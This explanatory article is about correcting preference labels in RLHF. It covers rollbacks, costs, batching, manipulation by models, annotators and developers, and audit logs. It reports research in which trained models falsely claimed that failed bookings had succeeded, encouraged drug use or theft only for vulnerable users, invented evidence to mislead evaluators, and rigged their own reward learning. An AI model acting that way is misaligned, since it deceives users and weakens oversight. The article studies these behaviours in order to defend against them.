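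The researchers also tried this subtraction on models trained on two standard image datasets with no added errors. Many of the first images whose training labels the models stopped predicting looked mislabelled or ambiguous, so the method might help reviewers find errors as well as reduce their effect. It may not work as well on preference labels used to train a chatbot, where scrambled labels and honest disagreement can look much the same.

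### OpenAI withdraws a flattering update

When a fault is recent and serious, the developer may be able to restore the previous model. OpenAI did this in April 2025 after an update to GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released the update over 24 and 25 April. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

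The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also believes that the user ratings probably made the problem worse, because people sometimes favour agreeable answers.

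The tests before release had not caught this. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release check specifically for flattery. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

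The problem was clear by Sunday, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid new problems. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

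A rollback needs no training, and the developer already knows how the old model behaves. But it removes the update's improvements along with the fault, and doesn't correct the process that produced it. OpenAI said it would also refine its training techniques and system prompts to steer later versions away from flattery.

### OpenAI's goblins return in the next model

Going back is much less useful when a fault has spread through several models. This happened when the reward for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality encouraged metaphors about goblins. OpenAI first noticed them in November 2025, after releasing GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overly familiar, so the company checked it for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for both words to be included in the check. Mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin"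 by 52%, but the increases didn't seem especially alarming.

Creature words became more common again with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation traced them to the Nerdy personality. Its instructions asked for playful language, which partly explained the creature words. To find the rest of the explanation, OpenAI compared answers to the same training tasks with and without those words. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers that contained them.

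This reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. During training, however, goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from one setting to the others. It had also reached GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, where the company found many goblins and gremlins, as well as suspicious numbers of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs turned out to be legitimate.)

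OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, but its changes to the reward and the training data came too late for GPT-5.5, which had begun training before anyone found the cause of the goblin mentions. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4, although OpenAI never released GPT-5.5 with the Nerdy personality.

OpenAI instructed GPT-5.5 in its coding tool, Codex, not to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query", as The Decoder quotes it. Adding an instruction takes the least work of any remedy and can take effect within hours, as the change to GPT-4o's system prompt did, but it leaves the model's parameters unchanged. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who want the goblin references back.

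An instruction also works only against a fault that somebody has noticed and can describe. It is easy to tell a model to avoid goblins, but an instruction not to prefer confident wrong answers is much less useful, because the model may be unable to identify which of its answers are wrong.

### Neither case began with a mislabelled pair

Both of OpenAI's cases involved faulty reward signals, so looking for misclicks would not have fixed either one. A user who gave a flattering answer a thumbs-up because they liked it had recorded a genuine opinion, and the trouble came from how those opinions combined with the other signals. In the goblin case, the fault was in a reward for a style.

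The cases are still useful for thinking about labels, because a batch of labels with a shared bias would affect the model through the same kind of reward. They also show how long a correction can take. OpenAI published its account of the goblins more than five months after the first investigation, and even then it was using an instruction to manage the habit in its newest model.

### Waiting for the next model

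If a fault is minor, the developer can correct the record and train the next model on it, which takes almost no work beyond the relabelling. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in the year before the flattery problem. Each involved new training after the initial stage, so OpenAI might have had to wait about ten weeks to use a correction to the training data.

In the meantime, users live with the fault, and the next model may learn it from the current model's answers, as GPT-5.5 did from earlier models' answers that mentioned goblins. The developer should check whether the next model will train on the current one's answers. If so, someone has to filter or replace those answers as well as correct the original labels. If the next training run starts before the corrections are ready, they will have to wait for the model after that.

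### What 2,000 corrections cost

The cost of getting corrected labels into a model is roughly

n · c + R + P + T + L

where n is the number of labels, c is the cost of relabelling each one, R is the cost of training the reward model, P is the cost of optimising the policy, T is testing, and L is the release. The formula assumes that reviewers have already found the errors. If they had to read all 100,000 labels to find 2,000 wrong ones, the search would cost far more than the relabelling. (For labels that an AI model produced, c is mostly computing time.)

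The following prices are purely illustrative. Relabelling costs $0.50 per label, training the reward model $2,000, optimising the policy $40,000, testing $15,000 and release $5,000. Correcting 2,000 labels and retraining then costs

2,000 × $0.50 + $2,000 + $40,000 + $15,000 + $5,000 = $63,000

Relabelling accounts for less than 2% of this. The table compares the remedies at the same prices. It assumes that DPO training costs $10,000, and that unlearning the old labels takes 2% of the original training for the reward model and 3% for the policy. These shares are close to the amounts of data that Liu and colleagues used, though computing costs may not fall in proportion.

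| Remedy | Relabelling | Reward model | Policy | Testing and release | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay from a checkpoint | $1,000 | $1,999 | $40,000 | $20,000 | $62,999 |
| Retrain with RLHF | $1,000 | $2,000 | $40,000 | $20,000 | $63,000 |
| Retrain with DPO | $1,000 | $0 | $10,000 | $20,000 | $31,000 |
| Unlearn and fine-tune briefly | $1,000 | $40 | $1,200 | $20,000 | $22,240 |
| Add an instruction | $0 | $0 | $0 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
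| Wait for the next model | $1,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $1,000 |

Replay saves only one dollar because, with 2,000 scattered errors, almost none of the original run can be reused. Unlearning cuts the cost of training from $42,000 to $1,240, but the total cost falls only to about a third because the developer still has to test and release the model. The tests are needed because a method that changes a model without repeating its training can damage unrelated abilities, as the loss of accuracy in the image classifiers showed.

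An instruction may need less testing than the table includes, particularly in an emergency. Waiting looks very cheap because the next model's budget already covers the training and testing, and the table leaves out the harm the fault does in the meantime.

### When to correct labels in batches

At these prices, retraining with RLHF costs $62,000 no matter how many labels have changed. Retraining separately for each of 2,000 corrections would cost about $124 million. A single run that includes all of them would cost $62,000, plus the $1,000 for relabelling.

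A batch makes early corrections wait for later ones, so the best size depends on the harm done by delay. Suppose a corrections arrive each day, and each does h dollars of harm for every day that it stays out of the model. If the developer retrains every D days at a fixed cost of F, an average of a · D / 2 corrections are waiting at any time. The daily cost is

F / D + h · a · D / 2

and it is lowest when

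D = √(2F / (h · a))

With 20 corrections a day and $0.50 of harm per label per day, the developer should retrain about every 111 days, in batches of about 2,200 corrections. If the harm is $50 per label per day, the best interval is 11 days. A cheaper remedy also justifies smaller batches: with unlearning, F is $21,240, and the interval at $0.50 of harm falls from 111 days to 65.

Retraining after each correction can be cheaper when corrections are rare and serious. Suppose one arrives every 100 days. A developer who retrains only after every second correction saves $62,000 but leaves the earlier error in the model for another 100 days. The saving is worthwhile only if that error does less than $620 of harm a day.

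Most developers also have a new model planned, so they often have to decide whether to pay for an extra run before it. If the next model is 30 days away and 2,000 corrections are waiting, an extra run that costs $62,000 is worthwhile only if the average wrong label causes more than about $1.03 of harm a day.

That average can hide important differences between errors. If 1,900 of the errors are unrelated misclicks and 100 come from a guideline that led annotators to prefer dangerous medical advice, the 100 may justify acting immediately. The developer could add an instruction or restore an older model the same day, then retrain as soon as possible and include the corrected misclicks in that run at almost no extra cost.

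Batching also prevents some unnecessary training. Under last-wins, the label in the tax example changes from A to B on day 5 and back to A on day 20. A developer who retrained after each change would pay $124,000 and end up with a model that had again learned the wrong deadline. If the developer instead batched changes until day 30, the label would be A again by then, so there would be no reason to retrain. The model would still have the wrong deadline, but the developer would have spent much less.

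However, a large batch makes it harder to tell which correction caused a new problem. A developer can make this easier by grouping the corrections by cause and training a separate reward model with each group. At $2,000 each, ten of these trial models cost half as much as one policy run, and they may reveal a harmful group of corrections before it reaches the chatbot.

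## Who could manipulate a revision, including the model itself

Before a developer spends $62,000 on retraining, it needs some assurance that the corrections are honest. Annotators, users and the developer's staff may each gain from changing a label. Training can also favour a model whose answers lead people to change their judgments, even if nobody intended this.

### Whose preferences count when they change

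Most training methods assume that a person's preferences stay the same. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. It writes the reward for an action as R_θ, where θ is the person's beliefs, tastes, mood and anything else in their state of mind that affects their rating. An AI system's actions can change θ, and the same action may then get a different rating.

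In one of their examples, Alice has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to order fast food. The assistant can't obey both instructions, so its developer has to decide which one it should follow.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding, and three of them are close to the rules for revising labels. Suppose the system takes a series of actions a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on, while the person's state moves from θ₀ at the start to θ_H at the end. The total reward could use

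- initial preferences: R_θ₀(a₀) + R_θ₀(a₁) + R_θ₀(a₂) + …
- current preferences: R_θ₀(a₀) + R_θ₁(a₁) + R_θ₂(a₂) + …
- final preferences: R_θH(a₀) + R_θH(a₁) + R_θH(a₂) + …

The choice makes a large difference in their example of Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first, Bob would rate being shown them at −100. But seeing them turns him into a believer, and a believer rates the same action at +100. If doing nothing is worth 0, three steps give these totals:

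| Preferences used | Show conspiracy theories three times | Do nothing three times |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | −300 | 0 |
| Current | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 0 |
| Final | 300 | 0 |

With current preferences, the system loses 100 on the first exposure, recovers it on the second, and comes out ahead on the third. It comes out ahead after a single exposure if final preferences are used, because Bob approves of his conversion once it has happened.

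### Initial preferences can lock in bad ones

Initial preferences look safe here only because Bob started out as a sceptic. If he was already a believer when the developer learned his preferences, the best policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he then lost interest for some other reason, the best policy would be to convert him again, against his current wishes. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Periodically updating the reward model may not prevent it, because if Bob is still a believer, he will express the same preference again.

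They give a more ordinary case in which a therapy chatbot learns Charlie's preferences while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. Training on those preferences would encourage the patterns, even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them.

Rewarding a system only for quick results doesn't solve the problem either. A system that ignores the future will choose clickbait, which wins attention immediately but loses the user's trust later. After withdrawing its flattering GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. On Carroll and colleagues' analysis, this should help with harms that users eventually notice, but it also gives a model more time to change what satisfies them.

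None of the eight objectives works in every example. Some of them reward influence the person would have objected to, and the most cautious often leave the system doing nothing.

### How closely the revision rules match

First-wins resembles scoring by initial preferences, and last-wins by final ones. If Bob labels an answer as bad when he is a sceptic and changes the label after he converts, first-wins keeps his original label and last-wins keeps the new one.

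The match is loose, though, because first-wins fixes each label when someone makes it, not at one starting point for the whole dataset. If Bob labels new pairs throughout the year, the record will contain his judgments as a sceptic in January and as a believer in December, which is closer to scoring by current preferences. Last-wins doesn't fully match final preferences either, because old labels that nobody reconsiders still reflect old preferences.

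A first judgment may also have been influenced. Carroll and colleagues compare standard RLHF to scoring by final preferences, because annotators judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them. No revision rule can restore an earlier judgment that nobody recorded.

Adjudication is closest to another of their objectives, which scores everything by one set of preferences that someone has chosen as correct. That works well if the choice is good, but the objective doesn't help anyone make it.

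### The child who picks which parent to ask

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study a related problem in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, where an agent learns what its goal should be while acting to achieve it. Their example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer as final. Becoming a banker is easier, so it gives a reward of 10, while becoming a doctor gives 1. The child knows that the mother will say banker and the father will say doctor.

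A child who wants the largest reward asks the mother. In a sense the child learns nothing from her, since choosing the parent already settles the answer. Armstrong and colleagues would call this process riggable. To test for this, they look at the average goal the agent will end up with:

P(banker | action) · R_banker + P(doctor | action) · R_doctor

The process is riggable if this average depends on what the agent does. In this example, the average is R_banker if the child asks the mother and R_doctor if the child asks the father.

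A riggable process can make an agent act against every goal it might have. Suppose the child loses 1 point for asking the mother, whatever career the child ends up in. The child still asks her, because that leaves 10 − 1 = 9 points, compared with 1 point for asking the father. Yet because of the penalty, asking her is worse both for a child who will become a banker and for one who will become a doctor.

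The agent may also avoid asking. In an experiment on a small grid, the agent gave each career a 50% weight until it asked one of the parents, both of whom would have said doctor. It learned not to ask and went straight for the banker's money. This earned 4.9 points by the agent's own calculation, but −0.1 by the goal that either parent would have given it.

### Facts the agent can't choose

If all four combinations of answers are equally likely, the average goal is the same whichever parent the child asks, so the process is not riggable. But the child's choice still changes the goal when the parents disagree. Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stricter condition, calling a process uninfluenceable if facts about the world determine the goal and the agent can only discover them. This holds if the child knows that the parents agree but not what they will say.

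Their chess example shows why the difference matters. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent normally gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it gets one if the opponent wins instead. The final reward is still equally likely to be for a white win or a black win, so the process isn't riggable. The agent swaps anyway, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

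Someone who can choose who reviews a disputed label can pick the reviewer most likely to approve the change they want. Suppose one reviewer approves 80% of requests to change a label in favour of the longer answer, and another approves 40%. Anyone who can choose between them has an 80% chance of success. If software assigns one of them at random, the chance is 60%, and knowing the reviewers' habits doesn't help.

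Random assignment still leaves the ruling to luck, but where reviewers differ over taste, it is probably the best a developer can do. For a request about the tax deadline, both reviewers would look up the same date. Their ruling would depend on a fact that neither they nor the person asking can change, which makes the process close to uninfluenceable.

Armstrong and colleagues also describe a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. An agent told to pursue whatever goal is in an envelope an hour from now has a reason to write the goal itself. It is safer to tell the agent to pursue the goal that would have been in the envelope if nobody had switched the agent on. For a disputed label, the equivalent is the ruling a reviewer would have made without hearing from the model. A developer can approximate this by having reviewers record a ruling before they read any defence the model has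 written.

### When a model could exploit a revision rule

Armstrong and colleagues write that a learning process humans can modify while it runs will "almost certainly be riggable". This seems like a strong argument against revision, because every rule except first-wins allows some modification.

But the result concerns an agent that chooses its actions partly for their effect on what it will learn, and a model trained once on stored labels doesn't do this. In DPO on a fixed dataset, nothing the model writes can change a label. In standard RLHF, the policy can exploit weaknesses in the reward model, but it can't persuade an annotator to reconsider a pair they have already labeled.

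The situation changes if the developer repeatedly releases a model, collects users' ratings and trains the same model on them. Each round makes highly rated answers more common, whatever the reason for the ratings. Training can therefore strengthen a habit of persuading users to change their minds, even in a model without any plan or information about how the company handles labels. The revision rule then matters because it determines whether ratings that users changed after talking to the model count.

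The risk would be greater for an agent that could contact reviewers or edit the label database during a long task, and whose reward depended on the result. MONA is meant to remove this kind of incentive.

### Models that learned to influence their users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this kind of repeated training on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to users simulated by other language models, which gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers trained the model on the results. The conversations covered therapy, bookings, politics and advice on risky choices.

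Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the booking task, the tool for buying tickets always failed, and users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted it, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In therapy conversations, it learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence when users wanted to hear that these were fine.

Those results assumed that every user would reward bad behaviour. In a further test, only 2% of the therapy users did, and the rest preferred sound advice. The model learned to recognise the 2% from background information about them and gave harmful encouragement only to them. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, it scored no worse than before.

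The experiments also suggest when later ratings would help. A traveller who finds out at the airport that there is no ticket would presumably want to replace the thumbs-up with a thumbs-down, so last-wins would work well. In the tests on risky choices, it could make things worse. There, a simulated user who followed the model's nudge towards something harmful had a good experience and rated the model's later messages more highly. (The researchers call this set-up unrealistic, but think a model could learn to find the few users who react this way.)

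They first tried mixing in ordinary safety data, which did little to stop the harmful behaviour even when it made up 75% of the training data. It did improve the model's scores on the standard tests, which could give developers false confidence. They then had another language model remove conversations it judged harmful before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking task the model replaced the lie with attempts to talk users out of travelling, which were harder to catch. For instance, it asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. A user who stays at home never discovers that the booking tool was broken, and so has no reason to revise the rating.

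All the users in these experiments were simulated, and the model was small and is now old. The researchers found the same pattern in several Gemma 2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, but they didn't measure how often real people give the kinds of ratings that produced it.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, also used simulated audiences, with models that competed to sell products, win votes or attract engagement. After a Qwen model was trained on audience feedback, its social media posts won 57.5% of comparisons with its earlier posts, but the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. A Llama model's posts also became more popular but contained less disinformation. The gains in persuasion seem to carry over to people, since human participants preferred the Llama model's later product descriptions to its earlier ones in 520 of 925 cases.

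### Real evaluators who approved more wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) give the most direct evidence about human reviewers. They used fairly standard RLHF to train small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then asked people to judge whether the results were correct. The 35 people who judged answers had three minutes for each, and the 10 students who judged programs had ten minutes and could run their own tests.

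After RLHF, the share of outputs that people approved rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. The table shows how often evaluators accepted a wrong output. For questions, the team tried two reward models, one built for the task and one trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare answers.

| Task | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
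|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models became better at defending wrong answers. They picked out misleading passages, kept their arguments consistent, and made up evidence that sounded more relevant. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer because of statistics the model had invented. The models' programs also became harder to read, so the students checking them relied more on their own tests, and incorrect programs often passed all of those tests.

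This matters for adjudication because a reviewer does much the same job. Suppose a model argues for reversing 100 correct labels. If the rates in the first row carried over, a reviewer would wrongly approve 41 reversals when the untrained model argued for them and 65 when the trained model did. Reviewers might do better with more time, since the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), far too much for most people to read in three minutes.

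Training caused this, although nobody instructed the models to mislead. The rewards came from human preferences or, for programs, from the two easiest tests, which resembled the tests people write for themselves. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the models misled people far less often.

### How much of this happens with stored preferences

Evidence on ordinary preference data points to a weaker effect. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Meta researchers measured how often annotators choose the answer that agrees more with the user. In HH-RLHF, annotators chose the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries.

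Some of that agreement is appropriate, because users are often right. The datasets differed most where agreement was wrong. When users made unjustified claims about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable one. So the instructions and the choice of annotators may matter as much as any general preference for flattery.

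*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) ran three tests of sycophancy on three open models after each stage of training. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Most of the sycophancy was already there after the previous stage, in which the models learned from example answers.

Lambert observes that most modern DPO data comes from AI judges, so this is a less direct test of human labels. Still, both papers suggest that training once on stored preferences pushes a model only modestly towards pleasing people. Williams and colleagues found much stronger effects from repeatedly training a model on the reactions of people it was talking to. Developers who train this way have the most reason to be careful about revisions, especially those that users make after further conversation with the model.

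### Annotators who cut corners or sabotage

People can also damage labels on purpose, or by doing the job badly. In *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, Cox (2026) reports for the news site 404 Media that OpenAI has hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations. They summarise what the user wanted, then rate and criticise several possible answers. Part of their work is to make ChatGPT less sycophantic.

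A week later, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported that several contractors on OpenAI projects had been fired for using AI to do their work. One contractor said "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. Mercor, which employs some of them, said its contracts forbid this and that it immediately removes anyone it catches.

This shortcut is a problem for a revision rule because the second opinion is no longer independent. A developer may believe that a person has reviewed a model's answer when the person has only passed on the verdict of another model, perhaps one from the same company. If both models favor confident answers, the review will appear to confirm that preference.

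Paying by the label would make such shortcuts more tempting. At $0.50 a label, someone who spends one minute on each earns $30 an hour, while someone who spends three minutes checking facts earns $10. Paying a fixed fee for every revision lets annotators earn money by changing labels that were fine. If revisions pay nothing, annotators have no financial reason to report their own mistakes. A flat fee for each review, whether or not the label changes, at least avoids rewarding one outcome over the other.

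Another contractor told Cox that they sometimes chose the worst answer to sabotage the training of various companies' models, and sometimes chose at random. They doubted that it made much difference, since hundreds of others were rating answers too.

They may be right, depending on the revision rule. If 200 annotators each label 500 of 100,000 pairs, one who always picks the worse answer spoils 0.5% of the dataset.

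- Under first-wins, the 500 bad labels stay in force even after the developer catches the saboteur.
- Under last-wins, if anyone may judge any pair again, a saboteur who overwrites 100 labels a day can spoil 3,000 more in a month.
- Under a time lock, the developer can replace the bad labels, but only if it catches the saboteur before the date.
- Under adjudication, the saboteur can't overwrite other people's labels alone, but the developer needs a reviewer to correct the original 500.

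Having several people judge each pair would dilute the damage, as the contractor assumed, but only on pairs that honest annotators also judged.

### Users and groups who exaggerate

Some people give false feedback to get a particular result. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines a training method as strategyproof if no labeller can get a model they like better by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others report. A weaker version of the definition allows a small incentive to lie.

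Simple averaging rewards exaggeration. Suppose five people rate how strict a chatbot should be, from 0 to 10, and the developer uses the average. Four of them answer 4, 5, 5 and 6. The fifth wants the result to be 6, but answering 6 makes the average 5.2, while answering 10 makes it 6. The median, or middle answer, is 5 in both cases, so exaggerating doesn't change it. But one middle value can't represent everything people want from a chatbot.

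Revision makes exaggeration easier. Someone who has to answer first doesn't know to exaggerate to 10, but someone who can see the other four answers and then change their own can work it out. Under last-wins, everyone might wait for the others and then adjust. Hiding the other judgments until the labels lock prevents this, but a group can still agree on its answers in advance. For example, one Telegram account asked its subscribers to vote down a note on X.

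It is often hard to tell such a lie from a correction. The strategyproofness paper leaves out labellers who flip individual labels after seeing the answers, because including them would blur the line between manipulation and fixing errors. A revision rule has to deal with those cases. Two people might make the same change to the same label, one because they noticed a mistake and the other because they want the model to favour their employer.

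### Developers who ask again until they like the answer

A developer usually has more power over labels than any annotator, and it benefits directly from a better test score. Selective rechecking can raise that score even when every correction is right. A developer can also get labels changed when they should not have been.

Suppose a label is a close call, and any one reviewer has a 30% chance of changing it in the developer's favour. If the developer can send it to three reviewers in turn and stop when one agrees, the chance of a change is

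1 − 0.7³ = 66%

Even if every reviewer is honest, a developer who can withdraw a request and submit it again can keep trying until a reviewer approves it. This is a slower version of what the child did by choosing a parent, and random assignment doesn't prevent it. Allowing only one review per label, unless someone produces new evidence, brings the chance of approval back to 30%.

A developer can benefit from not asking for a review, just as the agent benefited from avoiding both parents. Wen and colleagues add that the usual safeguard of developers reading a few outputs themselves may fail, because a persuasive model can mislead them too.

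### Random checks catch careless work better than targeted work

A developer could send a random 5% of every annotator's labels to a reviewer. The saboteur with 500 labels would have about 25 of them checked, and nearly all would be wrong. An honest annotator who is right 84% of the time would have about four wrong out of 25. Someone who labelled at random would have about 12 wrong, so random labelling would be detectable too.

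But suppose an annotator is honest except on 10 pairs that mention one company. The random sample has only a 40% chance of including any of them, and a single error among 25 labels looks like an ordinary slip. Checking a larger share of labels on subjects where somebody has an obvious interest would help.

Random checks have the same weakness against a model that manipulates only 2% of its users. A reviewer who reads 100 randomly chosen conversations would see about two with vulnerable users, and might dismiss both as isolated failures. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting suspicious outputs from the training conversations themselves, because general tests may never include the cues that trigger the behaviour.

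According to Cox, Project Lily's contractors pick their own tasks from a dashboard. This may be convenient and let people work on what they know, but anyone who wanted to influence a particular subject could look for tasks on it. Assigning tasks randomly among qualified people would make this harder.

### Neutral reviewers can still be fooled

Reviewers who don't work on the model and don't benefit from its score are a good defence against a developer that wants a particular ruling, but they are much less useful against a persuasive model. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had no stake in whether an answer was right and didn't know whether it came from the model before or after RLHF. They earned $3 for each correct judgment on a question and $1.50 for each wrong one. They put as much effort into judging the post-RLHF answers as the earlier ones, but accepted more wrong answers after RLHF.

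Capping how much each person can contribute offers similarly narrow protection. If nobody can supply more than 1% of the labels on a subject, a single saboteur does little harm, but 20 people acting together can still supply 20%. The cap also has to cover revisions, or one person could stay within it while labelling and then overwrite everyone else's labels.

Such a limit would not have protected the vulnerable users in Williams and colleagues' experiment, because each of them had very little influence on the model's general behaviour. The model treated them badly because they were the only people rating conversations of that kind, so no other ratings offset theirs. It would help to have other people judge a sample of those conversations, and to replace the users' ratings with their judgments when the two conflict.

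Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid annotator who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. This advantage of using paid annotators disappears if they chat with the model themselves before rating it, because the conversation can give it clues about them.

### Evidence that doesn't come from the model

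The strongest protection against a persuasive model is to accept only evidence that the model did not help produce, such as the tax authority's page. The model's own explanation should not count as evidence, however convincing it sounds.

The same applies to a model's account of its own reasoning. Williams and colleagues let trained models write private notes before answering. The notes almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading what the user had said. The researchers later asked the models whether an answer had been harmful, and the models reliably gave reasons why it wasn't. A reviewer who treated these notes as evidence would have upheld the wrong labels.

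Outside evidence is useful only if the reviewer has time to check it. The question-answering evaluators had the original passage, which contained everything they needed to reject a false argument. If a developer pays for independent review but allows three minutes for a long document, the reviewer may do little more than approve the model's own assessment.

This safeguard can't show whether manipulation caused a sincere change of opinion, such as a user coming to prefer a chatbot's blunt advice after six months. One of Carroll and colleagues' objectives scores actions by the preferences people would have developed without the AI system. A developer could approximate it by showing the same pair of answers to similar people who have not used the chatbot. If they also prefer the blunt answer, the chatbot is less likely to have caused the user's change of mind. If they don't, the chatbot may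 have manipulated the user, or it may have taught the user something the others haven't learned yet.

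## How versions and audit trails show which model used which labels

Reviewers and random checks can't protect labels for long if nobody can look up the results afterwards. When a database stores only the current label, a developer who catches a dishonest annotator can't find the labels that person changed or the models already trained on them. An audit trail keeps every judgment and change, so the developer can find the affected labels. To find the affected models, the developer also has to record which version of the labels each model was trained on.

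### What each entry should record

Instead of one field that holds A or B, the developer keeps a log and adds an entry whenever something happens to a label. For a judgment, the entry should contain

- the two answers, and the order in which the annotator saw them
- the judgment
- who made it
- when they made it, and when it reached the database
- the reason
- the version of the guidelines they were following

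Each correction, reviewer's ruling, or decision to leave a pair out of training is a new entry that points to the old one. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, expects buyers to discard a larger share of a vendor's early batches because of quality problems. Without an entry for each exclusion, nobody can later tell a rejected pair from a lost one.

The difference between when a label was made and when it was uploaded matters if data arrives late. Suppose an annotator labels data offline on day 11 and uploads the labels on day 13. A training run on day 12 can't have used them, but someone who rebuilt its snapshot from the dates the labels were made would include them.

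When a developer changes its policy on refusals, it can use the guideline version recorded with each label to list every label made under the old policy. Dates are a poor substitute because some annotators will probably keep using the old instructions for a few days.

The developer could record the reason for each label change with a short menu (misclick, new fact, new guideline, change of opinion) and a sentence in the annotator's own words. The menu makes the log searchable, and the sentence gives a reviewer an explanation to check.

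These records take little space. At one kilobyte per entry, three judgments on each of 100,000 pairs come to about 300 megabytes, far less than a single checkpoint of a large model.

### A fixed identifier for each snapshot

Before training, software turns the logged judgments into labels by applying the revision rule, averaging the scores and dropping some pairs. Two teams could start from the same log and end up with different labels, so the log alone doesn't show what a model learned from. A snapshot's record should therefore include the last log entry it covers, the revision rule and filters, the software version, and the resulting file.

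The file also needs an identifier that nobody can reuse for a different file, usually a cryptographic hash. The SHA-256 function, for example, turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. Reversing one label in 100,000 produces a very different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same string. Someone could reuse a name like "preferences-final", and the number of pairs stays the same if someone reverses a label. The developer must still keep the file, because people can use the hash to check a file but not to recreate it.

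Hashes can also reveal tampering with the log. Each entry gets a hash that depends on its own content and on the hash before it:

hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

If someone rewrites entry 2, h₂ changes, and so does every later hash. An insider who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the developer should regularly give the latest hash to someone outside the team. The rewritten log would then fail to match the outsider's copy. This check exposes later changes to the entries, but it can't show whether an entry was true when it was written, such as when an annotator falsely reported a misclick.

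Finally, each model's record should give the hash of its snapshot and name the models it depends on. A chatbot trained with RLHF depends on its reward model, and it may also have started from an older chatbot or been trained on another model's answers.

### The tax example as a log

Suppose the developer in the tax example uses adjudication. (The correction period that ended on day 10 then has no effect.) The log might look like this:

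| Entry | Day | Who | What happened | Reason given | Guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Annotator 1 | Prefers A | More concise | v3 |
| 2 | 5 | Annotator 1 | Proposes changing entry 1 to B | A has the wrong deadline; link to the tax authority's page | v3 |
| 3 | 12 | Training software | Reads snapshot S1 to train reward model R1 | Scheduled run | – |
| 4 | 20 | Annotator 2 | Prefers A | More concise | v3 |
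| 5 | 25 | Reviewer | Approves entry 2, so the label becomes B | Checked the deadline | v3 |

The model learned from label A. Entry 3 points to snapshot S1, which has that label because entry 2 was still waiting for a ruling. The log also shows that annotator 1 had reported the error a week before training, so the fault was a slow review, which retraining the annotators would not have prevented.

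The reviewer changed the label on day 25, at annotator 1's request. Annotator 2's judgment did not affect the label. A database that stored only the current label would show B on day 30, and anyone who looked would assume that the model had learned the right deadline.

R1 needs attention, and so does everything that depends on it. Suppose the developer used R1 to train chatbot C1, then fine-tuned chatbot C2 on some of C1's answers. C2 never used the label directly, but a search that follows the links from S1 will find C2. A reward model trained from scratch on the day 30 labels won't appear in the results. For a single label about one deadline, asking C1 and C2 when the tax return is due would probably be enough.

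A person should check the results of an automatic comparison before anyone retrains. Under last-wins, the comparison would mark R1 as out of date, although the reasons in entries 2 and 4 show that the error is in the record.

### UltraFeedback gave top scores to terrible answers

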